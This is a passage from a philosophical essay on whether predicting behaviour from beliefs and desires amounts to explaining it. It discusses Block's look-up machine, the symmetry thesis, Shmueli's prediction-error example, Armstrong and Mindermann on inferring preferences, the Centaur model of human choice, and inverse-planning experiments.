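Mindshaping doesn't show that there are no inner causes either. Mary has to understand the neighbour's remark, remember it and care about living up to it, and these look very much like beliefs and desires. The account also works only when those being predicted know what others expect of them or have learned the same norms. A hunter can set a trap by thinking about what a fox wants, but the fox doesn't know what the hunter expects and hasn't learned his norms. Nobody tries to live up to a false belief, so mindshaping can't easily explain why we can predict that Vicki will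 look for her violin in the wrong box. She may have learned from norms to look where she left things, but the observer still has to keep track of what she saw.

### Block's look-up machine

If having beliefs only means fitting a pattern, then anything that fits the pattern has beliefs, however it works. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that this is false.

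Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation with a judge for, say, an hour. Its programmers have already listed everything the judge could type first and chosen a sensible answer to each. For each of those exchanges, they have listed everything the judge could type next and chosen an answer again, and so on until the hour is up. The machine only looks up the conversation so far in its memory and prints the stored answer. It can discuss bread, poetry or its own childhood as sensibly as the programmers could. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence it displays is that of its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

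Dennett's discussion of complexity suggests one reply, that no such machine could exist. If a judge types only twenty words, choosing each from a vocabulary of a thousand, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, while the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. Anything that holds such a conversation in the real world must therefore build its answers from reusable parts. Dennett thinks the brain must do something like this, since it is finite yet can learn new words and behaviour almost without limit.

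No real machine could store the table, so anyone who can keep up a long conversation isn't using one, and the intentional stance is a safe guide in practice. But Block's objection doesn't require that anyone could build his machine. Dennett claimed that predictable behaviour is all there is to being a believer, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, provided we agree that the machine would have no beliefs.

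Pattern theorists can also say that the machine fits less of the pattern than it seems to. It can talk about bread but can't go and get any, though Block could fix this by giving it a body and a larger table covering everything it might see and do. It also feels no surprise and has no silent thoughts, so it lacks many of the dispositions in Schwitzgebel's stereotypes. This is harder for Block to fix, since a table of movements contains no feelings. But the reply from missing feelings helps only those who, like Schwitzgebel, count experience as part of belief. Dennett can't use it, because his test covers only behaviour.

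Dennett could instead add the small condition that a believer must produce its behaviour in some way other than looking up answers prepared for every occasion. This concedes Block's principle that what happens inside matters. It gives Fodor's view little support, because a brain could meet the condition without containing a separate state for each belief. The neighbour can still say that Mary wants bread, because nobody had time to write a table of answers for Mary.

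## Why predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it

Dennett's test for being a believer and Fodor's argument from success both rely on a connection between predicting what Mary does and explaining it. Many philosophers of science in the mid-twentieth century thought this connection was very close.

### The symmetry thesis

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) explain why the mercury in a thermometer drops for a moment and then rises quickly when the thermometer is plunged into hot water. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside the tube, so the mercury drops. Once the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass and rises. This explanation combines particular facts (the tube is glass, the water is hot) with general laws about heat and expansion. Together they logically imply that the mercury will drop and then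 rise. Hempel and Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to give an argument of this kind, in which every premise is true and at least one is a law.

Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanations and predictions have the same logical form. Both derive an event from facts and laws, and we call the argument an explanation if we already know the event has happened and a prediction if we don't. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. It implies that anyone who had the facts and laws beforehand could have used a good explanation to predict the event, and that a good prediction from true premises and laws explains the event afterwards.

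Hempel and Oppenheim meant the thesis to cover human behaviour too. One of their examples is a collapse in American cotton prices in the autumn of 1946. Newspapers reported that a big speculator in New Orleans had started to sell because he feared he held too much cotton, and that smaller speculators had panicked and copied him. Hempel and Oppenheim thought this explanation had the right form but was incomplete, because nobody could yet state precise laws about how people protect their money. In Mary's case, the law might be the one Churchland wrote out about wants, beliefs and actions. At five to eight the neighbour could use this law to predict Mary's walk, and at nine to explain it.

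Even if the thesis were true, successful prediction would not be enough for explanation, because an explanation's premises must also be true. Ptolemy's followers predicted the positions of the planets from false premises, so by Hempel and Oppenheim's standard they did not explain those positions. Douglas reports in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that Israel Scheffler made a related objection in 1957, that an explanation must be true to be acceptable, whereas a false prediction is still a prediction.

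The most famous objections are cases in which true premises predict an event without explaining it. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation for this difference. The probability of a storm given that we see the needle fall, written P(storm | fall), is high, but the probability given that somebody pushes the needle down, written P(storm | do(fall)), is no higher than usual.

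The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a similar problem with a flagpole. If the pole has height *h* and the sun is at an angle *θ* above the horizon, the laws of light imply that the shadow has length *s* = *h* / tan *θ*. With the sun at 45°, a ten-metre pole has a ten-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. But we can rearrange the equation to *h* = *s* tan *θ* and derive the height from the shadow just as rigorously, although the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres high. The neighbour also reasons backward when she sees Mary's shopping bag and works out that Mary wants bread, since the bag is evidence of the wish but doesn't explain it.

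The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the example of John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so it follows that Jones will not. The premises are true and the argument is valid, but the pills are irrelevant to why he doesn't become pregnant. Salmon concluded that to explain an outcome we have to cite its causes.

We often can't identify causes by observation alone. Suppose that on most mornings when Mary picks up her bag, she goes to the shop. Her wish for bread may make her do both. Or the sight of the bag by the door may make her pick it up and start wanting bread, and the wish then makes her go out. In either case, picking up the bag and going to the shop occur together, and once we know whether she wants bread, knowing whether she picked up the bag doesn't help us predict whether she will go. A neighbour who only watches could keep perfect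 records for years without finding out which explanation is right. She might find out by hiding the bag for a few weeks, since Mary would go out less often only if seeing the bag prompted the wish.

Critics also found explanations that could not have served as predictions. In 1959 Michael Scriven gave evolutionary biology as an example. Whether an animal's traits help it survive depends on its surroundings, and biologists usually can't predict how those will change. But after a drought, a biologist may be able to explain that the birds with deep beaks survived because they could crack the hard seeds that were left.

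Hempel and Oppenheim could answer that a biologist who had known about the drought in time would have predicted the survivors. The same answer works if Mary turns back at the corner because she remembers that she left the oven on. The neighbour couldn't have predicted this, but she could have if she had known what Mary was about to remember.

The answer fails when the causes do not determine the outcome. Suppose that only one in five people with a throat infection recover quickly if they take penicillin, and almost nobody does without it. If a patient takes penicillin and recovers quickly, the drug helps to explain why, although nobody could have confidently predicted the recovery. Davidson's point about competing considerations suggests that human action may often be like this.

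By the late 1960s most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis. Douglas thinks they overreacted by leaving prediction out of their theories of explanation altogether. When Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he even cut a paragraph arguing that explanations matter because they help us anticipate and control events. Douglas proposes that explanations are tools for generating new predictions, and that scientists should distrust an explanation that yields no testable ones. This is a sensible standard for attributions of beliefs and desires. Whether the neighbour thinks Mary goes because she wants bread or out of habit, she will expect Mary to leave at eight tomorrow. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about what Mary will do if she finds two fresh loaves on her doorstep.

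### Woodward's test and Craver's

James Woodward's account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) fits the neighbour's experiment with the loaves. On this account, we explain an event by showing what it depended on, so that we can say what would have happened if things had been different. The differences must come from interventions. An intervention on Mary's belief about the shop must affect her walk only through the belief, and must not coincide with anything else that affects the walk.

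The neighbour's attribution can meet this standard. A correct attribution implies that Mary would have stayed at home if she had thought the shelves were empty, and would have left an hour later if she had thought the shop opened at nine. The neighbour can make these claims without knowing anything about Mary's brain. If Mary is walking out of habit, the claims are false, and the attribution explains nothing even though it predicts the walk correctly every morning.

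Woodward's account also handles backup reasons, such as Mary's forgotten letter, better than simple dependence does. It lets us change one factor while holding others as they actually were. Mary did not think of the letter. If we hold that fixed and take away her wish for bread, she stays at home, so her walk depends on the wish in Woodward's sense. This helps Curry, who wants to explain actions without inner causes, but it also creates a difficulty for him, because the calculation uses a fact about what did and didn't cross Mary's mind on the way to the door.

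Some philosophers doubt that anyone could intervene on a belief alone. If a belief consists in a brain state, then changing the belief also changes the brain, and perhaps only the brain state causes the behaviour. Michael Baumgartner pressed this objection against Woodward around 2010. Woodward replied that we don't have to hold the brain state fixed as we would a rival cause, because changing the belief partly consists in changing the brain. The reply seems right. We can't raise the temperature of a gas without making its molecules move faster, so the same objection would wrongly imply that temperature has no effects.

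In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver argues that we explain what a system does by describing the parts of its mechanism, what they do and how they are organised. He thinks a model that only summarises how the output varies with the input describes what the system does without explaining it.

Craver's best-known example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the nerve impulse in a squid. They used these to calculate that the impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The equations include terms for how easily sodium and potassium cross the nerve's membrane at each voltage, but nobody then knew how they crossed. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the equations' success was not evidence for the mechanism they had imagined. Craver concludes that the equations did not explain why the membrane lets more sodium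 through at some voltages than at others. Biologists could explain this only after they discovered ion channels, proteins in the membrane that open and close.

The neighbour's attribution is much like those equations. It relates what Mary has seen and heard to what she does, and it passes Woodward's test if her behaviour changes with her belief and her wish in the way the neighbour expects. It fails Craver's test because it doesn't mention any parts. The neighbour hasn't said what in Mary's head stores the fact that the shop has bread, how this combines with the wish, or what turns a decision into movement. At best she has given an outline for others to fill in. On the inner-cause view, researchers will fill it in with states that correspond to the belief and the wish. On the pattern view, they may find no such states, and this wouldn't count against the attribution.

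Craver and Woodward agree on more than this contrast suggests. Craver uses interventions to decide whether something is part of a mechanism. It is a part if changing it changes what the whole system does and if setting the system going changes what happens in the part. Woodward accepts that someone who knows the parts can answer more questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Which standard we should apply depends on the question. The neighbour can explain why Mary went out by saying that she wanted bread, but can't explain how wanting bread gets a person out of a chair.

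### How leaving out a cause can improve prediction

One might still expect a neighbour who knows all the causes of Mary's behaviour to predict it better than one who knows only some. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that this isn't always so. She uses linear regression, a standard method of estimating how much an outcome changes with each of several factors. The expected squared error of a prediction has three components:

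expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation the factors don't account for. Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong model. Variance is the error that comes from estimating the model from a limited sample, since a different sample would have given somewhat different estimates. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove bias, while someone who only wants to predict may accept some bias if it reduces the variance by more.

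Suppose that the time Mary spends in the shop depends on how many items are on her list and how many friends she meets there:

minutes = *b* × items + 0.5 × friends + noise

Each friend Mary meets adds half a minute to her visit. The noise has a variance of 4, so it typically lengthens or shortens a visit by about two minutes. The neighbour has timed 25 visits and wants to predict the length of new visits with the same lists and numbers of friends. Mary tends to meet more friends when her list is long, so the neighbour can partly predict the number of friends from the list. The squared errors of her best predictions of that number add up to 12.5 over the 25 visits.

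If she uses both causes, the model has no bias, but she has to estimate two coefficients. On average, each estimate adds the noise variance divided by the number of visits, which is 4/25 or 0.16. The expected squared error is therefore 4 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 4.32. Using only the list removes one 0.16, but ignoring the friends adds 0.5² × 12.5 / 25 = 0.125. The total is then 4.285, so she predicts slightly better by leaving out the friends, even though they affect how long Mary stays.

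In general, according to a result that Shmueli cites, leaving out one real cause improves prediction if the noise variance is greater than the square of that cause's coefficient times the leftover sum. Here 4 is greater than 0.5² × 12.5 = 3.125. Leaving out a cause is therefore more likely to help when the data are noisy or scarce, when the cause has a weak effect, or when it is closely correlated with the causes that remain. The advantage disappears as the neighbour collects more visits like the first 25:

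| Visits timed | Expected squared error with both causes | With the list only |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.320 | 4.285 |
| 32 | 4.250 | 4.250 |
| 100 | 4.080 | 4.165 |
| 1,000 | 4.008 | 4.129 |

The gain at 25 visits is less than one per cent, so it is hardly a reason to prefer false models in general. But people often have to judge others after seeing them only a few times, and a cruder model may then predict better. This may partly explain why participants in Eyal and colleagues' experiments did no better, and sometimes did worse, when they imagined another person's situation in detail. They may have considered real influences but misjudged how large they were.

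The shorter model also overstates the effect of the cause it includes, the length of Mary's list. Mary meets more friends on days when her list is long, so the model counts some of the time she spends chatting as an effect of the list. Its predictions stay fairly accurate as long as lists and friends keep varying together. If all her friends went away on holiday, the neighbour would expect Mary to take longer than she does.

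Shmueli's result implies that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show whether Mary's beliefs cause her behaviour. They may affect what she does even if a simple behaviour rule predicts it better than a model of her beliefs does. Attributing beliefs to her could also predict her behaviour better than any rival method without those beliefs being its cause.

### Opposite goals with the same behaviour

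With unlimited data, the neighbour wouldn't have to worry about variance. But even if she knew exactly what Mary would do in every possible situation, she couldn't work out from this alone what Mary wants, because every goal is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, given suitable assumptions about how the person pursues it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this mathematically. They represent a person's goals by a function *R* that says how good each action would be for her in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns goals into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality and all her biases. Her behaviour in every situation is then *p*(*R*). Now define an opposite planner, −*p*, which does with any set of goals what *p* would do with the reverse of those goals, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*).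 If we reverse both the goals and the planner, we get

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*),

which is exactly the behaviour we started with. A Mary who wants bread and is good at getting what she wants will behave just like a Mary who wants to be without bread and is perfectly bad at it. Other combinations produce the same behaviour too:

| What Mary wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To have bread | She does what serves her goals best |
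| To be without bread | She does what serves her goals worst |
| Nothing | She has a fixed response to each situation, whatever her goals |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what she does | She does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

The Mary who wants nothing is close to what Rosenberg thinks people are really like. Asking Mary what she wants doesn't show which version of her is real, because her answer is part of her behaviour. The neighbour's loaves don't show this either, because each version of her responds to them in the same way. The experiment can show that Mary's walk depends on how much bread she has, but to conclude that she wants bread, the neighbour has to assume that she acts more or less sensibly.

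Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any combination of goals and planner produces the person's behaviour in one short step, so none can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself.
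2. The strange combinations, such as having no goals and a fixed response to everything, take only a few extra instructions once we have that description. They are therefore among the simplest available.
3. Reversing a sensible combination takes two minus signs, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original.
4. The sensible combination is probably more complex than the strange ones, because it also has to specify how, and how far, the person departs from rationality.

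Armstrong and Mindermann support the last step with an experiment in which the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's goals and planning would have to separate the part of each price that reflected what they wanted from the part that reflected the irrelevant number. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture, and they grant that the other steps assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stood for the sensible combination.

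"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Drawing on work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, it warns that whatever the machine does, the person might have a goal for which its actions are at least half as bad as they could be. More observation would not reduce this risk unless the machine's designers built in assumptions about how people pursue their goals.

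People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we can't have learned these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. They also describe a method that could use such an assumption, in which we first model a person as rational apart from random mistakes, then adjust the model to fit her systematic errors.

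Dennett could say there was never a real choice between these descriptions. If being a believer just means being predictable as a rational agent, then a Mary who reliably gets herself bread wants bread. "She wants to be without it, and fails every time" would only be a perverse way of saying the same thing. This reply answers the case of the reversed Mary but helps less with ordinary cases. A man who says he wants to stop smoking but buys cigarettes every day may want to stop and lack self-control, or he may want to smoke and say otherwise to please his wife. Neither description is perverse, and the choice between them depends on how rational we take him to be.

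Someone who holds the inner-cause view can answer that researchers can also examine the brain, whereas the mathematics considers only how a planner turns goals into actions. They might find that Mary compares several options before she acts, which would count against a fixed response to everything. The minus signs would be harder to rule out. If researchers found a signal that rises when she thinks about bread, and a process that chooses the option with the strongest signal, one could still insist that the signal measures how bad an option is for her and that she always picks the worst. To reject this, we would need an account of what makes a state a desire, which the evidence from the brain doesn't supply. We could say that a state which regularly makes someone pursue a thing is a desire for it, or appeal to the pleasure that Carruthers builds into desire.

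### Prediction first in psychology

Psychologists have a similar dispute about which kind of model to build. In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) warned that much of what psychologists study may be too complicated for any model that people can understand. Researchers might then have to choose between complex models that predict behaviour accurately but ignore what we know about minds and brains, and elegant ones that predict it poorly.

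*Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* argues that the field's focus on causes has filled it with intricate theories of mechanism whose power to predict future behaviour is small or unknown. It recommends methods from machine learning, above all testing a model on data not used to build it. Such tests matter because a flexible theory can always fit old results, including patterns that are due to chance. It also suggests that better prediction may eventually lead to better explanation.

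Del Giudice, in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, objects that researchers often take a model built for prediction and treat it as an account of causes. Such models are often biased on purpose, like the one that ignores Mary's friends, or too complex for anyone to interpret. Yarkoni and Westfall are right that psychologists should test their theories on new data, but accurate predictions on new data of the same kind are evidence about what people will do if nobody intervenes. A therapist who wants to help someone change a habit needs to know what effect an intervention will have.

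Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried the predictive approach on a large scale. They described 160 psychological experiments in ordinary English and recorded what each participant chose at each step. The collection, called Psych-101, contains more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks that include gambling, memory and learning. They used it to train Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's language model, to predict the participants' choices, and called the result Centaur.

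The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants and tested how well Centaur predicted these people's choices. They scored each prediction by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

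Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. It had been trained on a task in which people send spaceships to find treasure, and it still did well when the story was about magic carpets (0.51, against 0.61 for a psychologists' model, where lower is better). Its training also included tasks with two options and with more than three, and on a gambling task with three options it scored 0.42, against 0.98 for a psychologists' model. On questions from a law school admission test, it did better than the original Llama (1.65 against 1.92), but there was no psychologists' model to compare it with, and a score of 1.65 means that it gave people's actual answers a probability of only about 19%.

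Centaur does not explain why people choose as they do, and its makers present it mainly as an aid to finding out. In one case study, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people switch between two simple rules, counting the positive ratings and following the most reliable expert. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this explanation did not. They found that people seemed to blend the two rules instead of switching between them. A model that took a weighted average, which anyone can read and understand, predicted choices as well as Centaur did. This is roughly what Yarkoni and Westfall had hoped for, but the improved model describes only how choices depend on ratings, and nobody had yet shown that people do this averaging in their heads.

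The strongest criticism came from psychologists who build models of mental processes. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur's makers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but Orr and colleagues reply that such a theory has to propose mechanisms and that Centaur proposes none. Any serious theory of memory, for example, rules out people remembering an event more easily as time passes, or remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict such behaviour as readily as it learned to predict real human behaviour, if its training data contained it.

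Orr and colleagues also question whether Centaur faces the same tasks as people do. Many of the original participants looked at pictures or responded under time pressure, whereas Centaur reads a written description. They point out that nobody had tested whether people respond the same way to the written versions. They also note that the model has 70 billion parameters, about 7,000 for every choice in the data. That comparison is a little unfair because training adjusted only a small added set, equal to about 0.15% of the total, but this still leaves roughly ten adjustable parameters for each choice. Memorising the data would not explain Centaur's success with new participants, but a model this flexible can pick up regularities in people's behaviour without working in anything like the way people do.

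In 2025 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory and found that it could recall 256 digits, whereas most people can recall about seven. A good account of human memory should predict what happens when the list gets longer, and Centaur gets this wrong. In Woodward's terms, it correctly predicts the effects of some changes, such as replacing spaceships with carpets, but is badly wrong about others. It fails Craver's test more completely, since nobody has shown that any part of the network corresponds to a part of a human mind.

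*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) goes further and questions whether matching behaviour could ever be enough, because a system that thinks and one that doesn't can receive the same score if we compare only their outputs. It criticises Centaur's supporters for assuming without argument that anything which does what a mind does also works like one. Neural networks are partly inspired by the brain, but they differ from it in too many ways for the resemblance to justify that assumption. This is Block's objection to Dennett applied to a real machine. Binz and colleagues have a partial defence, because they also report that training Centaur on human choices made its internal activity better at predicting people's brain activity. But one pattern of activity can predict another even if different processes produce them.

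Rosenberg thinks folk psychology finally has a rival in neuroscience. Centaur is not another, even though it often predicts people better than psychologists' theories do, because a rival would also have to explain why people act as they do, and Centaur doesn't. Nor has it dispensed with talk of beliefs and desires. To predict what Mary will do this morning, it would need a plain English description of her situation, which would probably mention that she had run out of bread and thought the shop was open.

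## Whether adults predict others by rules or by a model of the mind

Centaur often predicts people's choices correctly, although nobody has shown that it contains a model of their minds. People may also predict one another largely without such a model. Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, argues that we usually anticipate what others will do from their situation, their past behaviour, the groups they belong to and the sort of people they are. We consider their beliefs mainly when they have surprised us and we want to know why. On this account, the neighbour expects Mary at the shop at eight because Mary usually goes there then. She wonders what Mary believes only when Mary does something unexpected, such as walking straight past the shop with her bag.

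### Predicting without beliefs

Hempel and Oppenheim's symmetry thesis concerned the logical form of explanations and predictions. Andrews attacks a psychological version of it, which assumes that people use the same mental process for both. On this view, people predict by starting from a belief and a desire and working out the action, and they explain by starting from the action and working back to the belief and desire. The developmental psychologists Elizabeth Robinson and Peter Mitchell described explanations as "backward predictions", and Andrews finds the same assumption in both Fodor and Churchland, although they agree on little else.

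In one of her examples, Alfred wants milk and believes the store has some, so a friend predicts that he will go there. Someone who has just seen milk in Alfred's refrigerator asks why he is going. She learns little from hearing that he wants milk, because she wants to know what is wrong with the milk he has, or why he needs so much. In another example, Brenda leaves her husband of twenty years after discovering that he had an affair. Her belief that he cheated and her wish not to be married to a cheat explain the divorce, but a friend who had heard about both would have been rash to predict it.

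These examples show that a good prediction can be a poor explanation, and the other way round, but not that people use different mental processes to predict and to explain. A friend might have used a model of Brenda's mind to put the chance of divorce at 40%, and could still use the same model to explain the divorce once it happened. Andrews's claim about mental processes therefore needs support from experiments.

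The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2003 that many social exchanges require no thought about beliefs. One of his examples was tit-for-tat, a strategy for people who deal with each other repeatedly and can either cooperate or cheat. Someone who follows it cooperates the first time and then does whatever the other person did last time. A baker who uses this rule to decide whether to give a customer credit only has to remember whether she paid last time. Bermúdez also pointed to routines such as eating in a restaurant, where the waiter and the customer each know what the other's role requires.

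The baker can use tit-for-tat to decide how to treat Mary, but that is different from predicting what she will do. He also has to decide what counts as cheating. If Mary pays too little because she misread the price, he may want to know what she thought the bread cost before he refuses her credit. Rules of this kind work best when nobody makes such mistakes.

Philosophers who think we predict people by modelling their minds can accept that we also take shortcuts. Alvin Goldman holds that we understand others by imagining ourselves in their place, but he allows that someone who has done this successfully several times can later rely on past experience instead. The neighbour may have worked out long ago why Mary goes to the shop, and now expects her there without working it out again. Andrews replies that the rules need not come from an earlier model, because infants anticipate what people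 will do and there is no good evidence that infants attribute beliefs.

Andrews's claim about explanation also needs testing, because people can explain a surprising act without mentioning beliefs. If Mary walks past the shop, the neighbour may say "she thinks it's closed", which cites a belief, or "she's getting forgetful", which cites a trait. In a 2016 article, Joanna Korman and Bertram Malle examined whether people turn to traits or reasons when behaviour puzzles them. Malle had earlier found that the more intentional an act seems, the more often people explain it by reasons, which suggests that they would at least look for a reason first. Andrews herself thinks people explain in many ways, and she counts anything that satisfies the person who asked as an explanation. So people at most tend to predict by rules and explain by beliefs.

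### Working back from an action

The most precise account of how people might use a model of the mind is inverse planning. An observer who does this asks which beliefs and desires would have led a roughly rational person to act as she did. The answer also depends on how likely those beliefs and desires were to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(desire, belief | action) ∝ P(action | desire, belief) × P(desire) × P(belief)

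The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the formula assumes that what the person wants has no bearing on what she believes.

Suppose an office has coffee behind a door on the left and tea behind a door on the right. Ann is new, and equally likely to want either. The chance that she has the places right is 0.7, and otherwise she has them swapped. There are four possibilities:

| What Ann wants | Where she thinks the drinks are | Probability | Which way she goes |
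|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | The right places | 0.35 | Left |
| Coffee | Swapped | 0.15 | Right |
| Tea | The right places | 0.35 | Right |
| Tea | Swapped | 0.15 | Left |

Ann goes left, but her phone rings and she returns to her desk without opening the door. Only the first and last rows fit what she did. An observer who considers both rows gives coffee a probability of 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), which is 0.7. Another observer ignores Ann's beliefs, treats her as if she knew where everything was, and is certain that she wants coffee.

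When Ann finishes her call, both observers expect her to go left again. So does anyone who relies on the behaviour rule that people usually resume what they were doing. To find out how these observers reason, an experimenter has to change what Ann knows or where the drinks are:

| What happens before Ann sets off again | Chance of left, considering her beliefs | Chance of left, ignoring her beliefs | Chance of left, by the behaviour rule |
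|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone shows her a correct map | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| She watches someone swap the drinks | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The map matters because if Ann wants tea and had mixed up the two places, she will now go right. If she does, an observer who considered her beliefs can explain why, but one who ignored them has to suppose that she has changed her mind about coffee.

Testing whether people predict by rules or by a model of the mind requires a case where the methods give different answers, such as one in which a belief changes. In routine cases like Ann's second trip, every method gives the same answer. The false-belief task is based on the same reasoning, which applies here to observers who may attribute desires correctly but leave out beliefs.

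The example also shows why an observer might sensibly ignore Ann's beliefs. When both drinks are equally likely, the probability that she wants coffee, given that she goes left, is the probability that she is right about where the drinks are. If that probability were 0.99, an observer who ignored her beliefs would be almost exactly as accurate, with less work. The neighbour is in a similar position, because most people nearby know where the shop is.

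### The food trucks

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested inverse planning on short animations of a student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes visit his campus, which has only two parking spots for them. In one animation, he can see from his office that the Korean truck is in the nearer spot, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and goes to the Korean one.

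Viewers judged that the man in the film liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They attributed to him a desire for something that never appears on screen. A rule such as "people want what they walk towards" would not produce that answer.

Sixteen people rated, on a seven-point scale, what the student wanted and what he had believed in 73 such scenarios. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with those of a computer model that works backwards as the observer of Ann did. In the model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs and heads for the food he likes best after allowing for the effort of walking, though he occasionally takes a step that isn't the best one.

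The researchers built three rival models. One assumes the student always knows where the trucks are. Another ignores the effort of walking. The third, a cue-based model, leaves out planning and predicts ratings of the student's beliefs and desires directly from his movements, using weights fitted to people's answers. This model still attributes beliefs and desires, so it is like the neighbour who sees a bag and thinks "she wants bread" rather than a pure behaviour rule.

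In a second experiment, 176 people were asked which of three food carts stood in which of three places, a question that didn't mention the mind. They couldn't see the carts, but they knew that a person preferred Afghan food to Burmese and both to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scenario the person looked at the north spot, went far enough to see the west spot, and returned to the north. Most participants worked out that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west, where the person must have found it closed.

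The table gives the correlations between people's judgements and each model's, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Where the carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the person knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cue-based | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

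Inverse planning clearly did better on desires and on the carts, but the cue-based model tied with it on beliefs, which matter most here. Baker and colleagues point out that the cue-based model's predictions about beliefs fell mostly into two clumps and showed little of the variation in people's ratings. It also needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, whereas the same inverse-planning model was used for both. These are good reasons to prefer inverse planning overall, but because the models tied on beliefs, the first experiment does not rule out that people judge beliefs from simple cues.

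The evidence about desires has another weakness. The 73 scenarios fell into seven types, such as walking straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Once Baker and colleagues took account of the type, the model's finer predictions about individual scenarios barely correlated with people's ratings of desire (0.07), though they correlated somewhat with ratings of belief (0.28). Participants evidently noticed the overall shape of a path, but there is little sign that they weighed each extra step when judging desires. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which no rational person would have taken the path shown, so the comparison covers only behaviour that suits the model.

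The second experiment is the best evidence that people consider what others see and believe. Participants were looking for food carts, and the person's beliefs were useful only for finding them. The cue-based model did much worse there, although the estimate of its fit was very uncertain.

### What a good fit shows

A close match between the model and people's ratings shows that their judgements depend on roughly the things the model uses, such as what someone could see from where he stood, but it doesn't show that they apply Bayes' rule in their heads. Baker and colleagues say that their claim is about what people work out, and that people might use different steps from the model's. For example, an observer could guess the student's desires first, use them to guess his beliefs, and go back and forth until the two were consistent. Like Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, the model doesn't specify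 the mechanism, even for the observer's own reasoning.

The fit between the model's ratings and the viewers' ratings shows nothing about the person observed. The student in the animations was a triangle that moved along paths the researchers had chosen, and it had no desires. Films of real students would not have changed this, because the researchers would still have compared the model's ratings with the viewers' ratings. If sixteen neighbours watched Mary walk to the shop out of habit and all decided that she wanted bread, a model that gave the same answer would match their judgements perfectly, even though the answer was wrong.

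Baker and colleagues recognise this possibility. They think people may plan efficiently when they walk to get food, in which case observers who assume efficient planning will often be right. But observers could apply the same assumption where people choose less well. Experiments in which people violate the rules of rational choice surprise us, and Baker and colleagues take this surprise as evidence that our everyday theories of minds are "rational to the core", whether or not minds are. Rosenberg could accept all of this, and he too thinks that people constantly use a theory of belief and desire.

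### When people leave beliefs out

The food-truck experiment asked participants to rate the student's beliefs, which made those beliefs hard to overlook. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (*Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, 2026) object that researchers have generally looked for the ability to read minds under the most favourable conditions and neglected how people actually use it.

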